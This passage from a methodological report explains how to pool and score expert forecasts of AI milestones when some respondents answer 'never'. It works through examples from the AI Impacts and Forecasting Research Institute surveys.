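Fitting a curve can also remove doubt from the forecasts of people who didn't say "never". A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found that when the fit is poor, the curve tends to go through two of the points and miss the third by a lot, instead of missing all three by a little. The missed point is always the 10% or the 90% one. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which Adamczewski calculated as an odds ratio of 777.

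He blames the squared error, which counts a miss of 5 percentage points the same at 50% as at 99%. Going from 50% to 55% is a small change of opinion, while going from 94.9% to 99.9% cuts the chance of *no* arrival by a factor of about 50. He recommends the log loss instead. For each point, with stated probability p and fitted probability F, this is

−[p × ln(F) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − F)]

The penalty grows without limit as F approaches 100%, unless p is 100% too. This stops the curve from ignoring a 90% answer.

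The log loss improves on the squared error for ordinary answers, but a stand-in for "never" that was harmless under the squared error can now distort the rest of the fit. The respondent who typed "never" for 90% has a point at 100 million years, and the log loss heavily penalizes a curve that comes close to 100% there. The only gamma curves that stay far enough below 100% for that long are ones that rise very slowly. The best of them gives roughly 30% at both 20 and 60 years, where the respondent had said 10% and 50% (own arithmetic). An analyst who switches to the log loss should therefore treat "never" separately first.

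Adamczewski estimated that the squared error gives extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. He then tried the log loss, two other standard families of curves (the Weibull and the generalised gamma) and a "flexible" family of his own that passes through all three points exactly. None of these dramatically changed the pooled curve. He suggests that this is because most of the gamma fits were already acceptable, though he admits that he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

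This is good evidence that the choice among these curves hardly affects the pool. It doesn't show whether allowing for "never" would affect it, because he names no family of curves that can level off below 100%. His flexible curves can have an upper bound, but on a curve for waiting times that bound is a latest possible date, which rules out "never".

An exact fit at least keeps the respondent's probability below 90% for 100 million years. Before then, the probability depends on the stand-in and on how the curve joins the points. If the curve rises in a straight line on a logarithmic time scale, the probability after 200 years is 53% with a stand-in of 100 million years and 67% with a stand-in of 1,000 years (own arithmetic). Nothing the respondent said helps to choose between the two stand-ins.

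### A curve with a free ceiling

Berkson and Gage's curve, F(t) = (1 − p) × G(t), is better suited, with a gamma curve as G(t) and the ceiling c = 1 − p fitted to the answers. It needs no stand-in number for "never", because "never at 90%" means that c is at most 90%. But c is a third unknown, in addition to the gamma curve's two parameters, and three answers are often too few to determine it.

Take the same respondent again, with 10% in 20 years, 50% in 60 years and "never" for 90%. The "never" only limits the ceiling, which leaves two points to determine three unknowns. For each ceiling between 50% and 90%, some gamma curve goes through both points exactly (own arithmetic):

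| Ceiling | Arrival within 60 years | Within 100 years | Within 200 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 70% | 50% | 66% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 50% | 75% | 89% | 90% |
| 100% (ordinary gamma) | 50% | 78% | 98% | 100% |

The first three rows are consistent with the respondent's answer, and the last contradicts it. The choice of row makes no difference at 60 years but a large difference at 200. An analyst who needs only a pooled median that falls among the stated dates can use any row, but the answer to whether the group expects the milestone at all depends on the choice.

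People who give probabilities for fixed years supply three proper points, and in principle these can reveal a ceiling, because a curve that is about to level off must already be slowing down. In practice the slowdown is far too small to measure. Assume that G is exponential, so that c and the conditional median are the only unknowns. The answers for 20 and 40 years then determine the ceiling:

c = F(20)² / (2 × F(20) − F(40))

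With C's exact probabilities, 11.7% and 20%, the formula returns the correct ceiling of 40%. If someone gives 5% for 10 years and 10% for 20 years, a 40-year answer of 15% produces a ceiling of 20%, 18% produces 50%, and 19% produces 100%. The 10-year answer doesn't help choose between these ceilings, because all three imply a 10-year probability between 5% and 6% (own arithmetic). A respondent who rounds to the nearest 5% would have to choose between 15%, which implies an 80% chance that the milestone never arrives, and 20%, for which the formula has no solution.

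This calculation also assumed an exponential shape. If the analyst lets the shape vary too, even exact answers leave no spare data to check the fit. A slowdown between 20 and 40 years could then mean that the respondent's probability is approaching a ceiling, or only that their forecast has a long tail of late dates.

The analyst could instead estimate a single ceiling for the whole survey, which hundreds of respondents together might determine more precisely. But A and C would then share one probability of "never", and the pool would no longer reflect their disagreement about it. The estimate would also still depend on the assumed shape, because however many people respond, the analyst can't tell a ceiling from a long tail if nobody gives a probability for any year after the 40th. Adding a fourth question, which asks for the probability that the milestone *ever* arrives, would help far more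 than using a more sophisticated curve. The answer gives c directly, so the other three answers can be used to fit the shape of G.

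## Pooling "whether" and "when" separately

An analyst can ask each forecaster whether the milestone will ever arrive and, if so, when, then pool the two sets of answers separately. A single forecaster's answers combine into one curve, F(t) = (1 − p) × G(t), where p is the never mass (the probability that the milestone never arrives) and G(t) is the probability that it arrives by time t if it arrives at all. Two-part pooling applies the same formula to a group, using one p pooled from everyone's never mass and one G pooled from everyone's conditional forecasts.

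Medical statisticians have split waiting times like this since the 1940s. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, trace the idea to Boag, who in 1949 was studying how long cancer patients lived after treatment. The survival times of those who died of the disease followed a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale. Boag reasoned that if many patients were still alive and symptom-free ten years after early treatment, the treatment must have cured some of them permanently. He therefore put the cured patients' share of the probability at infinity and fitted the curve only to the rest. In the records of 121 women with breast cancer, he found a significant cured share. Berkson and Gage took up the model in 1952, and statisticians still treat cured patients' event times as infinite, according to a review by Amico and Van Keilegom.

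Doctors can't yet tell a cured patient from one who will relapse next year. Maller and colleagues reanalyzed Boag's data and estimated the cured share at 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 48%. Deaths nearly stopped after 90 months, which looks like a plateau, but one more woman died at 120.6 months. A study can estimate the cured share reliably only if it runs at least as long as the slowest fatal case.

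A forecaster can state p directly, which removes that difficulty. The new difficulty is that each forecaster in a group has their own p and their own opinion about the dates, whereas Boag had only one cured share to estimate, for one population of patients.

### The procedure

1. Average the never masses, with whatever weights the forecasters have. This gives the pooled p.
2. Rescale each forecast to total 100%, and pool the rescaled forecasts by averaging either their dates or their probabilities. This gives the pooled G.
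3. Multiply G by 1 − p to get the group's curve.
4. For the median, find the date at which (1 − p) × G(t) reaches 50%, which means the date at which G(t) = 0.5/(1 − p).

Every date in step 2 is finite. C has no unconditional median, but C's median given arrival is 40 years, and an analyst can average that with 5 and 15.

In the running example, the pooled never mass is 23%, so the probability of arrival is 77% and the group's median is the 65% point of G. Averaging the conditional dates gives an exponential curve with a median of 20 years and a 65% point of 30.5 years. Averaging the conditional probabilities gives a curve with a median of 13.2 years and a 65% point of 23.4 years (own arithmetic).

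With two-part pooling, the analyst can again average dates for a group that includes C. It also removes most of the sudden jumps in the median. Raising C's never mass from 49% to 51% now moves the median from 28.1 to 28.5 years (own arithmetic), whereas the same change left no finite median when the analyst averaged the unconditional dates. The pooled median is finite whenever the average never mass is below 50%, as with the linear pool.

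Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, give a general reason for working in this order. They argue that some events are "basic" and others "derivative", and that it can make sense for a group to settle its probabilities for the basic events first and let these constrain the rest. "Arrives at all" is a fair candidate for a basic event, with "arrives by 2060" derived from it. The argument fits only loosely, though, because "arrives by 2060, given that it arrives at all" describes a conditional probability, not an event that a group could pool first.

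### Whose timing should count

Both of these medians are later than the linear pool's 17.1 years, even the one that averages probabilities at every step. The extra delay comes from C. In the linear pool, C contributes at most 40 points to the sum for any date. With equal weights in step 2, C gets a third of the weight on *when* the milestone arrives, even though C thinks it probably won't.

The alternative is to weight each person's timing by the probability they gave to arrival. These are the 43%, 39% and 17% that A, B and C got from averaging before rescaling, and they change the results a good deal (own arithmetic):

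| Weights on timing | What is averaged | Median, given arrival | Median | Arrival within 10 years | Arrival within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | dates | 20 years | 30.5 years | 22% | 63% |
| Equal | probabilities | 13.2 years | 23.4 years | 33% | 63% |
| By arrival probability | dates | 15 years | 22.9 years | 28% | 69% |
| By arrival probability | probabilities | 10 years | 17.1 years | 38% | 68% |

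The choice between pooling dates and pooling probabilities matters a lot in the first ten years and hardly at all by the fiftieth, but the choice of weights matters both early and late.

The last row is the linear pool, and it agrees with the linear pool at every date, not only at the median. To see why, let wᵢ be forecaster i's ordinary weight and aᵢ = 1 − pᵢ their total probability of arrival. The pooled probability of arrival is a = w₁a₁ + … + w_ka_k, and the weight on forecaster i's timing is vᵢ = wᵢaᵢ/a. Then

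a × [v₁G₁(t) + … + v_kG_k(t)] = w₁a₁G₁(t) + … + w_ka_kG_k(t) = w₁F₁(t) + … + w_kF_k(t)

The a in front cancels the a in each vᵢ, and aᵢGᵢ(t) equals Fᵢ(t). At 17.1 years, for instance, the three conditional probabilities are 91%, 55% and 26%. Their weighted average, using the weights above, is 65%, and 65% of 77% is 50%.

Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, show more generally that updating a linear pool of several people's opinions on a piece of data gives a linear pool of their updated opinions, with each person's weight multiplied by the probability they had given to the data and then rescaled. Here the "data" is the supposition that the milestone arrives. Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, credits the result to Raiffa (1968) and states a stronger form for two people, in which only these weights give that answer unless the two already agree about the conditional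 question.

Two-part pooling with these weights and averaged probabilities is therefore a longer way to calculate the linear pool. It becomes a different method when the analyst averages dates instead of probabilities, or uses other weights for timing.

With equal weights and averaged probabilities, the difference between the linear pool's probability and the two-part pool's at any date equals the covariance, across forecasters, between the total probability of arrival and the conditional probability of arrival by that date. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and it is the amount by which the average of their products exceeds the product of their averages. At 17.1 years the linear pool gives 50% and the two-part pool 44%, so the covariance is 6 percentage points (own arithmetic).

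It is positive here because the doubter also expects the latest dates. If A and C swapped their probabilities of "never", so that the forecaster with the earliest dates gave it 60%, the linear pool's median would move from 17.1 to 31.2 years. The two-part median would stay at 23.4 (own arithmetic), because equal weights on timing ignore which forecaster has the doubts.

### The case for discounting the doubter

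Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, illustrates this with a thought experiment. Alice gives a 90% probability to no outbreak of a disease and 10% to a mild one. Bob is certain of a severe one. When an outbreak occurs, Alice must become certain that it is mild, while Bob remains certain that it is severe. Someone who meets them only then, and thinks them equally credible, would split the probability evenly. But someone who heard their earlier forecasts should be less inclined to believe Alice about the severity, because she thought an outbreak unlikely. If the two began with equal weights, the rule in the last two rows of the table gives Alice a weight of 9% and Bob 91% (own arithmetic).

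C is in Alice's position. Yang concludes that we should require updating and pooling to give the same result in either order only when the experts agree about everything outside the event. For date forecasts, that means they all give "never" the same probability. Together with some standard assumptions about rational choice, this weaker requirement leads back to the linear pool.

Equal weights on timing can also produce a result that no member of the group would accept. Suppose two forecasters both give 20% to arrival by 2050. One puts the other 80% on later dates. The other thinks current methods will either work soon or never, and puts 80% on "never". The pooled probability of "never" is 40%, which leaves 60% for arrival. Given arrival, the two forecasters' probabilities of arrival by 2050 are 20% and 100%, which average 60%. The group's probability of arrival by 2050 is therefore 60% of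 60%, or 36%, although both members say 20% (own arithmetic). Weighting each forecaster's timing by their probability of arrival gives 20%.

Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, call the condition violated here Unanimity, and point out how odd it would be for a board to take a bet that every member considers bad. In this case the group would pay up to $36 for a ticket worth $20 to each member. A rule that violates Unanimity isn't necessarily a bad one, since they also prove that no rule can satisfy Unanimity along with three other attractive conditions. The linear pool satisfies Unanimity but violates another of the conditions, that updating and pooling give the same result in either order.

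Russell and colleagues show that giving that up also has a drawback. In their example, a board is split into two equal camps that disagree about whether an anvil factory and a balloon factory will succeed. The board averages its members' probabilities, then averages them again with the same weights after the members update on news about anvils. A stockbroker who knows this can sell the board two gambles that together cost $38,000 and pay back $37,000 whatever happens.

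A group can be exploited in the same way if it publishes an unconditional date from the linear pool and a conditional date from an equal-weight average. In the running example, these dates are 17.1 and 13.2 years. The probability of arrival within 13.2 years is 44% under the linear pool and, given that the milestone arrives at all, 50% under the conditional forecast. A trader sells the group a $100 ticket on arrival within 13.2 years for $44 and a $50 ticket on "never" for $12. The trader then pays the group $50 for a $100 ticket on arrival within 13.2 years, refundable if the milestone never arrives. The payouts cancel in every case, and the trader keeps $6. This is the report's own arithmetic, and it ignores the problem of settling a bet on "never". Using either set of weights for both dates prevents the exploit.

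### The case for a full say

Pettigrew reports that Julia Staffel thinks the weights change too much. In her example, two polling experts, Nate and Ann, have been equally accurate throughout their careers. Ann gives an event 80%, Nate gives it 20%, and it happens. Their weights go from 50–50 to 80–20 after a single forecast. If Ann then gives another event 90% and Nate gives it 10%, the pooled figure is 74%, and Nate's long record counts for very little.

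Pettigrew agrees that this is counterintuitive but defends it. He says the next event can restore the balance just as fast if Nate was more confident of it. He also compares the weights to someone's beliefs about a trick coin that comes up heads either 20% or 80% of the time. After 500 heads and 500 tails, the two possibilities are equally likely, and one more head must still move the probabilities to 80–20.

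His first reply doesn't help much with an AI milestone. The analyst changes the weights once, on the supposition that the milestone arrives, and uses them for one question, so C has no chance to regain weight from a later event before the forecast is published. The coin is a better defence, but only for a group in which, as with the two possible coins, one member has the right probabilities and the others are wrong about everything. Nate and Ann are each right about some things and wrong about others, and AI forecasters probably are too.

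Two-part pooling can give historians more weight on "whether" and engineers more on "when", which the linear pool doesn't allow. In the earlier case of A and C alone, separate weights of 80% produced a total of 136%. If C keeps an 80% weight on "never" and A's 80% applies to the timing instead, the pooled probability of "never" is 48% and the probability of arrival is 52%, which add up to 100% by construction. Averaging the conditional dates gives a median of 12 years given arrival. The unconditional median is 56 years, because arrival has a probability of only 52%, so reaching 50% overall means going to the 96% point of the conditional distribution (own arithmetic).

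An analyst who knows the reasons behind a forecaster's doubts can also choose weights between these two sets. C's 25 points for catastrophe don't express an opinion about the technology. Excluding them raises C's probability of arrival to 53%, so C's timing could count for 53% as much as A's instead of 40%. If all of B's doubts are about the technology, the group's median is then 18.5 years with averaged probabilities and 24.9 with averaged dates (own arithmetic). These medians fall between those for the two sets of weights, and the intermediate weights seem to represent C's view more honestly than either set. This approach requires asking people why they doubt, which few surveys do.

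Someone who answers a flat "never" has no conditional forecast to pool. With equal weights and averaged dates, raising C's probability of "never" to 99.9% puts the group's median 45 years away. At 100%, C drops out of the timing forecast and the median falls to 22.5 years, so more doubt from C makes the group expect the milestone sooner. If weights are proportional to the probability of arrival, C already has almost no weight in the timing forecast at 99.9%, and the median is 21.9 years at both 99.9% and 100% (own arithmetic). A survey could ask the flat doubters to imagine being wrong and give a date anyway, but it is hard to know what such an answer would mean.

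For a large survey with no information about motives, weighting by the probability of arrival is the safer default. Equal weights are justified only if there is reason to think that the people who doubt arrival are as good as anyone at judging the dates.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between April 20 and May 11, 2026 answered in two parts, so it suits this method well. Besides the 80% for AGI before 2100 and the conditional median of 2050, the experts gave two more conditional dates, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% turns these into unconditional probabilities (own arithmetic):

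| By | If it happens before 2100 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| end of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the date when the conditional forecast reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the levels published for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them gives the middle of 2057. If the curve flattens as it rises, as an exponential curve does, the answer is 2056. Any curve through the published points has to cross 62.5% between 2050 and 2065, so the condition makes "2050" earlier than the unconditional median, most likely by six or seven years.

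How much of the remaining 20% is never mass makes no difference to the median, because the panel's curve reaches 50% well before 2100.

Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a conditional median of 2047. The Institute's summary has no other points on their curve. If their curve is as spread out after the median as the experts' curve, their unconditional median is around 2054.

These dates are sensitive to the 80% figure. The experts' unconditional median would be 2053 at 90% and 2063 at 70% (own calculation, by linear interpolation between the published points). Below two-thirds, the required level would rise past 75%, and the published dates would no longer be enough to locate the median.

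On other questions, the margin above 50% is smaller. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. If the same people also dated the event on the condition that it happens by then, the unconditional median would fall at the 81st percentile of the experts' conditional dates and the 71st percentile of the superforecasters'. The public's answers would have no median before 2051, however early their conditional dates were (own arithmetic).

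### Why the panel's medians don't multiply exactly

The 40% for 2050 would be exactly right for one person who held both opinions. But the Institute's figures are medians across a panel, taken separately for each question, and the person with the median answer on "whether" may be far from the median on "when".

Suppose a panel has three members. Their probabilities that AGI arrives are 100%, 80% and 50%, and their conditional probabilities for 2050 are 70%, 50% and 20%. The two medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the median of the members' actual forecasts for 2050 depends on who gave which answer (own arithmetic):

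| The three members | Their forecasts for 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 100% × 70%, 80% × 50%, 50% × 20% | 70%, 40%, 10% | 40% |
| 100% × 50%, 80% × 70%, 50% × 20% | 50%, 56%, 10% | 50% |
| 100% × 20%, 80% × 70%, 50% × 50% | 20%, 56%, 25% | 25% |

All three panels would publish the same two medians. The product is right in the first row because the members rank in the same order on both questions, so those who doubt arrival more also expect it later. It would also be right if everyone gave arrival the same probability. In a real panel the two orders presumably agree only in part, so 40% by 2050 and a median of about 2057 are estimates of what the panel believes, and readers can't tell from the published figures how far off they could be.

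Averages have the same problem in a milder form, because the error equals the covariance between the two answers, which the Institute could publish for each date. A simpler fix is to multiply each panelist's two answers, which the Institute already has, to get that person's unconditional probability for 2050, and then take the median or mean. This requires no assumption about how panelists' answers are related.

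## When forecasts stop at a horizon

The Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast reaches 50% well before its cutoff at 2100, but many surveys have much earlier cutoffs, when the group's forecast may still be below 50%. An analyst can pool such answers without guessing how much of the remaining probability belongs to late dates and how much to "never", but the result is sometimes a range of dates instead of one date.

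### One horizon for everyone

The linear pool for a given year depends only on each forecaster's probability of arrival by that year. If everyone reports probabilities for each year up to H, the pooled curve is exact up to H, however the forecasters would divide the remaining probability between later years and "never". An analyst can therefore find the pooled median if and only if the average probability of arrival by H is at least 50%.

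Suppose A, B and C report their probabilities for every year up to the 20th. By then they give arrival 94%, 54% and 12%, an average of 53%. The median is 17.1 years, exactly as it was with their full forecasts. If they stop at year 15, their last answers are 88%, 45% and 9%, which average 47%. The analyst can then say only that the median is later than 15 years, and "later" includes "never". (Rescaling the answers to total 100% would produce a date inside the window, but as the answer to a different question.)

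The 15-year answers are still enough to put the 40% date at 10.8 years (own arithmetic), and no opinion about what happens after year 15 could change that. The 47% is also worth publishing, because a median of "later than 15 years" would be equally true of a group that gave the milestone a 2% chance of arriving by then.

### Horizons that differ

Forecasters often stop at different years, especially when an analyst merges several surveys. Let Hᵢ be the last year for which forecaster i gave a probability. After Hᵢ, that person's curve can't fall below Fᵢ(Hᵢ), and it can't rise above 100%. The two extremes correspond to two ways of placing the missing probability:

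- all of it on "never", so that the curve stays at Fᵢ(Hᵢ) for good
- all of it just after Hᵢ, so that the curve jumps to 100%

Pooling each forecaster's lowest possible curve gives a lower curve L(t), and pooling their highest possible curves gives an upper curve U(t). The true pool lies between them, so its median falls between the date U reaches 50% and the date L does.

Suppose C reports only to year 10, with a probability of 6.4%, while A and B give full forecasts. If the other 93.6% falls just after year 10, the pooled probability jumps from 38% to 69%, so the median is at year 10. If all of it is on "never", C contributes 6.4 points forever, and A and B have to supply the other 143.6 of the 150 points needed. They do so after 18.4 years. The pooled median is therefore between 10 and 18.4 years. The table repeats the calculation for other forecasters who stop at year 10 (own arithmetic):

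| Who stops at year 10 | Earliest possible median | Latest possible median |
|---|---|---|
| C | 10 years | 18.4 years |
| A | 13.5 years | 24.6 years |
| B | 10 years | 33.6 years |
| A and C | 10 years | 31.1 years |
| B and C | 10 years | never |
| all three | 10 years | never |

C leaves out 94 percentage points of probability and A only 25, yet the range for the median is wider when A stops than when C does. C's missing points can't delay the median much, because C gave little probability to the years around it. The median has a latest possible date only if the reported probabilities eventually average at least 50%. When B and C stop, A's curve approaches 100% but theirs stay at 33% and 6%, so the average never exceeds 47% and the median has no latest date.

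One more answer from C can narrow the range, depending on the question. If C also gives a probability of 11.7% for year 20, the range shrinks to between 16.6 and 18.4 years. If C instead gives a 40% probability that the milestone *ever* arrives, the range hardly changes, running from 10.3 to 18.4 years (own arithmetic). Asking "ever?" shows how much C doubts the milestone, but it does little to locate a median that falls soon after the horizon.

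An assumption can also limit where the median falls. If C's probability of arrival in each later year is no higher than the average over the first ten, the median is between 16.9 and 18.4 years (own arithmetic). That assumption seems reasonable for a forecaster with no particular date in mind, but it would be wrong for one who expects nothing until a new generation of hardware appears in year 12.

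### Averages of dates have no upper limit

Quantile averaging works much worse with a horizon. If C's forecast stops at year 10, the analyst knows only that C's 50% date is later than 10 years. With A's 5 years and B's 17.5, the average is at least (5 + 17.5 + 10)/3, or 10.8 years. It has no upper limit, because C's date could be any year after the tenth, or never.

Extending the questionnaire raises the minimum average by four months for each extra year C answers, but it still sets no maximum. If C reports to year 50, the average is at least 24.2 years, and if C reports to year 100, it is at least 40.8 (own arithmetic).

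The median of the dates does have an upper limit. If the forecasts are 5 years, 17.5 years and, from C, later than 10 years, the median is between 10 and 17.5 years. If C's forecast extends to 17.5 years and C still expects no arrival by then, the median is exactly 17.5 years, whatever C thinks about later years.

### Full automation of labor

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 774 people answered the question about full automation of labor (FAOL). Half of them gave probabilities for fixed years, the last of which was 2073, 50 years away.

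| Within | Mean probability of FAOL | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6% | 0% |
| 20 years | 12% | 2% |
| 50 years | 25% | 10% |

On average, these respondents put three-quarters of their probability beyond the last year they could comment on. Their linear pool has a median of "after 2073", and their answers are not enough to narrow it further.

For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), by contrast, the pool passes 50% inside the window, with mean probabilities of 18%, 35% and 55% for 10, 20 and 40 years. The last fixed year was 40 years away, a discrepancy that Grace and colleagues trace to a mistake in an earlier survey. A straight line between the last two points puts the median 35 years away (own arithmetic), close to the 34 years that Grace and colleagues got from fitted curves. The survey's abstract presents 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL in the same form, although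 respondents' answers support the HLMI date far better.

The 2116 date depends partly on the tails of the fitted gamma curves. For a respondent who answers 0%, 2% and 10%, the median answers in the table, the best-fitting gamma curve has a median about 150 years away. A curve that levels off at 20%, leaving 80% for "never", fits those answers just as well but has no median (own arithmetic).

The published date also depends on the other half of the sample, who gave dates for fixed probabilities. They were much more confident, with a median answer of 100 years for a 90% chance. Grace and colleagues weighted the two halves equally and say they don't know which format is more accurate.

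The raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated are enough to bound the pooled FAOL median without fitting any curves.

1. Before 2073, the people who gave probabilities average at most 25%, so the people who gave dates would have to average at least 75%. At most half of them had passed their 50% date by then, and at most 85% had passed their 10% date. Even if the first group is counted at 100%, the next 35% at 50% and the rest at 10%, the average is only 69%. The median is therefore no earlier than 2073.
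2. At least 85% of the people who gave dates put their 90% date within 500 years. By 2523 they therefore average at least 85% × 90%, or 76.5%. The other half average at least 24.7%, as they already did in 2073. Together that makes 50.6%, so the median is no later than 2523.

This gives a range of 2073 to 2523 (own arithmetic). The individual answers would probably narrow it, but most of the 450-year width is there because nobody asked the forecasters a question that would have reduced it. Similar reasoning puts the median of everyone's 50% dates between 2073 and about 2223, a range one-third as wide.

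Adamczewski recalculated three dates for this pool: 2051 for 20%, 2110 for 50% and 2843 for 80%. The answers support these dates very unevenly. The 20% date is inside the 50-year window, and the 50% date is outside it but has an upper limit. The 80% date has no upper limit, because even if the people who gave dates eventually reach 100%, the pool stops at 62% unless the other half move some of their missing probability onto real dates (own arithmetic). The year 2843 therefore comes mainly from the shape of the gamma curve.

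Changes between surveys are also hard to read from dates past the horizon. Grace and colleagues give the first three rows of this table, and Portfolio reports the 2098 in the last:

| Survey | 10% date for FAOL | 50% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2037 | 2116 |
| 2024 | not reported | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2023, the median moved 22 years earlier, while the 10% date moved one year later. Both changes could be real if more respondents came to expect the milestone eventually but not soon. The 10% date is better evidence of what people think because only it falls inside the window, although just 97 people answered in 2016. The coding of "never" also changed. In the 2022 survey, Grace and colleagues replaced it with the latest year that any other respondent gave, rather than with 100 million years. Few people typed "never", so this change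 probably explains little of the 48-year drop.

If the 2024 survey kept the 50-year limit, its horizon was 2074, and the new median is again beyond it.

Bounds also allow some comparisons that the raw answers don't. Adamczewski points out that an analyst can't simply average the fixed-year answers on HLMI and FAOL, because one set stops at 40 years and the other at 50. With equal weights, the two groups average 23.5% at 20 years, which both questions covered. Before 2063 they can't average more than 40%, and their stated answers don't guarantee a higher average even in the long run. So their joint median is after 2063, and the answers set no latest date for it (own arithmetic).

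### Open upper bounds on forecasting platforms

A forecasting platform avoids unequal horizons by giving every forecaster the same range. On Metaculus's question about the first general AI system, the range runs through 2199, and each forecast gives a single probability for later dates and "never" combined.

The community's August 2025 median of July 2032 is unconditional, because the 100% total includes the 1.4% probability above the range. If all of that 1.4% meant "never", the median given arrival would be the date by which the community put the chance of arrival at 49.3% (half of 98.6%, own arithmetic), which is barely earlier.

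If the milestone never arrives, forecasters will keep moving their dates later after July 2032 passes, and the outcome will eventually count as "after 2199". The August 2025 forecast will then get the same score as if the machine had arrived in 2200. Nobody who made that forecast will live to see the score, so forecasters have little reason to think carefully about the last bin. The 1.4% is therefore much weaker evidence about "never" than July 2032 is about the date.

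A nearer upper bound can hide far more. If A, B and C used a platform with a 20-year range, the platform would display a median of 17.1 years, with 47% above the range. Half of that 47% would stand for "never", but a visitor who saw only the median would have no reason to suspect this. With a 15-year range, 53% would lie above the range, so the platform could only display the median as "after the range".

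### What to publish

An analyst whose pool hasn't clearly reached 50% by the horizon can publish "after year H", a range, or an extrapolated date. Here are all three for the example in which C stops at year 10, and for FAOL in 2023 (own arithmetic, except for the 2116):

| | C stops at year 10 | FAOL, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| After year H | after 10 years | after 2073 |
| Range | 10 to 18.4 years | 2073 to 2523 |
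| Extrapolated date | 17.0 years, if C's chance of arrival in each remaining year stays constant | 2116, if gamma curves describe the tails |

Reporting "after year H" needs no assumption and is hard to misquote, but it discards information about later years from people who forecast further ahead. It is the best choice when everyone shares a horizon, because the range would then run from H to "never" and add nothing.

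A range suits groups with mixed horizons, where it can be narrow enough to be useful. Readers may mistake it for a margin of error, so it needs a sentence of explanation. The range 2073 to 2523 shows only which medians are compatible with the answers. It doesn't include sampling error or measure how much researchers disagree. Its ends are extreme cases, and there is no reason to think the midpoint, 2298, is a good guess.

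An extrapolated date is the only one of the three that fits into an economic model or a chart of forecasts over time. It can also be accurate. The 17.0 years in the table is almost exactly right, even though the method assumes that C is certain the milestone will eventually arrive. That assumption causes little error there because the median comes only seven years after C's horizon. But the 2116 date is 43 years past the horizon of half the sample, and 2843 is 770 years past it. An analyst who extrapolates that far should calculate the date under at least two assumptions, one of which allows for "never".

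People who quote these forecasts rarely mention the assumption. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines its "aggregate forecast" as the average of fitted curves, so a careful reader can work out that its date for full automation of labor (FAOL), 2116, is partly an extrapolation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for decision-makers, summarizes the FAOL result as a shift from 2164 to 2116, and that summary doesn't mention a horizon or a fitted curve. The review also describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the survey question told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

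Adamczewski recommends reporting the years when the curve reaches 20% and 80% instead of the median year. This is good advice when both years are inside the horizon. His own headline range, 2048 to 2103, combines HLMI with FAOL and uses the median of the probabilities. Its later end is past the last fixed year of either question. For FAOL alone, with averaged probabilities, the same approach would give a range of 2051 to 2843.

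Reporting the probability people gave for a year they were asked about avoids the problem. For FAOL, a report could say, "Researchers who were asked about fixed years gave a 25% chance by 2073 on average. Fitted curves for the whole sample reach 50% in 2116, but the answers alone would allow any date from 2073 to 2523 for that 50% point."

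## How the treatments can be tested against outcomes

The pooled median for A, B and C ranges from about 11 years to "never", depending on the treatment. To find out which treatment forecasts best, an analyst has to score the pooled forecasts against what happens. The score should be proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. The usual proper scores need some adjustment to handle "never".

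### Scoring a forecast that includes "never"

A common score for date forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let O(s) be 0 until the milestone arrives and 1 from then on. The score is

CRPS = ∫₀^∞ [F(s) − O(s)]² ds

and lower is better. On any single date, the squared gap is the Brier score for the question "has it arrived yet?", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every date.

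Suppose the milestone arrives in year 8. From then on the gap is 1 − F(s), which for the linear pool of A, B and C is always at least 23%, the probability it gives to "never". Each later year therefore adds at least 0.23², or about 0.05, to the score, so the total is infinite. Forecasters who give "never" 1% and 99% both get infinite scores too, so the CRPS can't rank them. If the milestone never arrives, the score is infinite for everyone who gave arrival a probability above zero.

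Stopping the integral at a horizon fixes this. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) derive the resulting score by cutting off the forecast in the same way as the observation, so that everything after the horizon becomes a single outcome. The score is proper for the part of the curve before the horizon.

The integral has to stop at the horizon whether or not the event happens. *Countdown Regression* (2018) introduced a "survival-CRPS" whose integral stops there only if the event hasn't been seen, and otherwise runs past it. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) shows that this score isn't proper when everyone has the same fixed horizon. Forecasters do best by claiming that the event is certain to happen by the horizon or just after it, whatever they believe. For AI milestones,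 the score would reward people for hiding their probability of "never".

The logarithmic score is simpler. It uses one-year bins for the first 20 years and another bin for "not by year 20". The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the bin containing the actual outcome, so scores closer to zero are better.

The table scores two of the pooled forecasts, the linear pool (median 17.1 years) and the two-part pool with equal weights and averaged dates (median 30.5 years). The arrival is at the end of year 8, and the CRPS stops at year 20 (own arithmetic):

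| Outcome and score | Linear pool | Two-part pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival in year 8, CRPS | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Arrival in year 8, log score | −3.57 | −3.89 |
| No arrival by year 20, CRPS | 2.8 | 1.2 |
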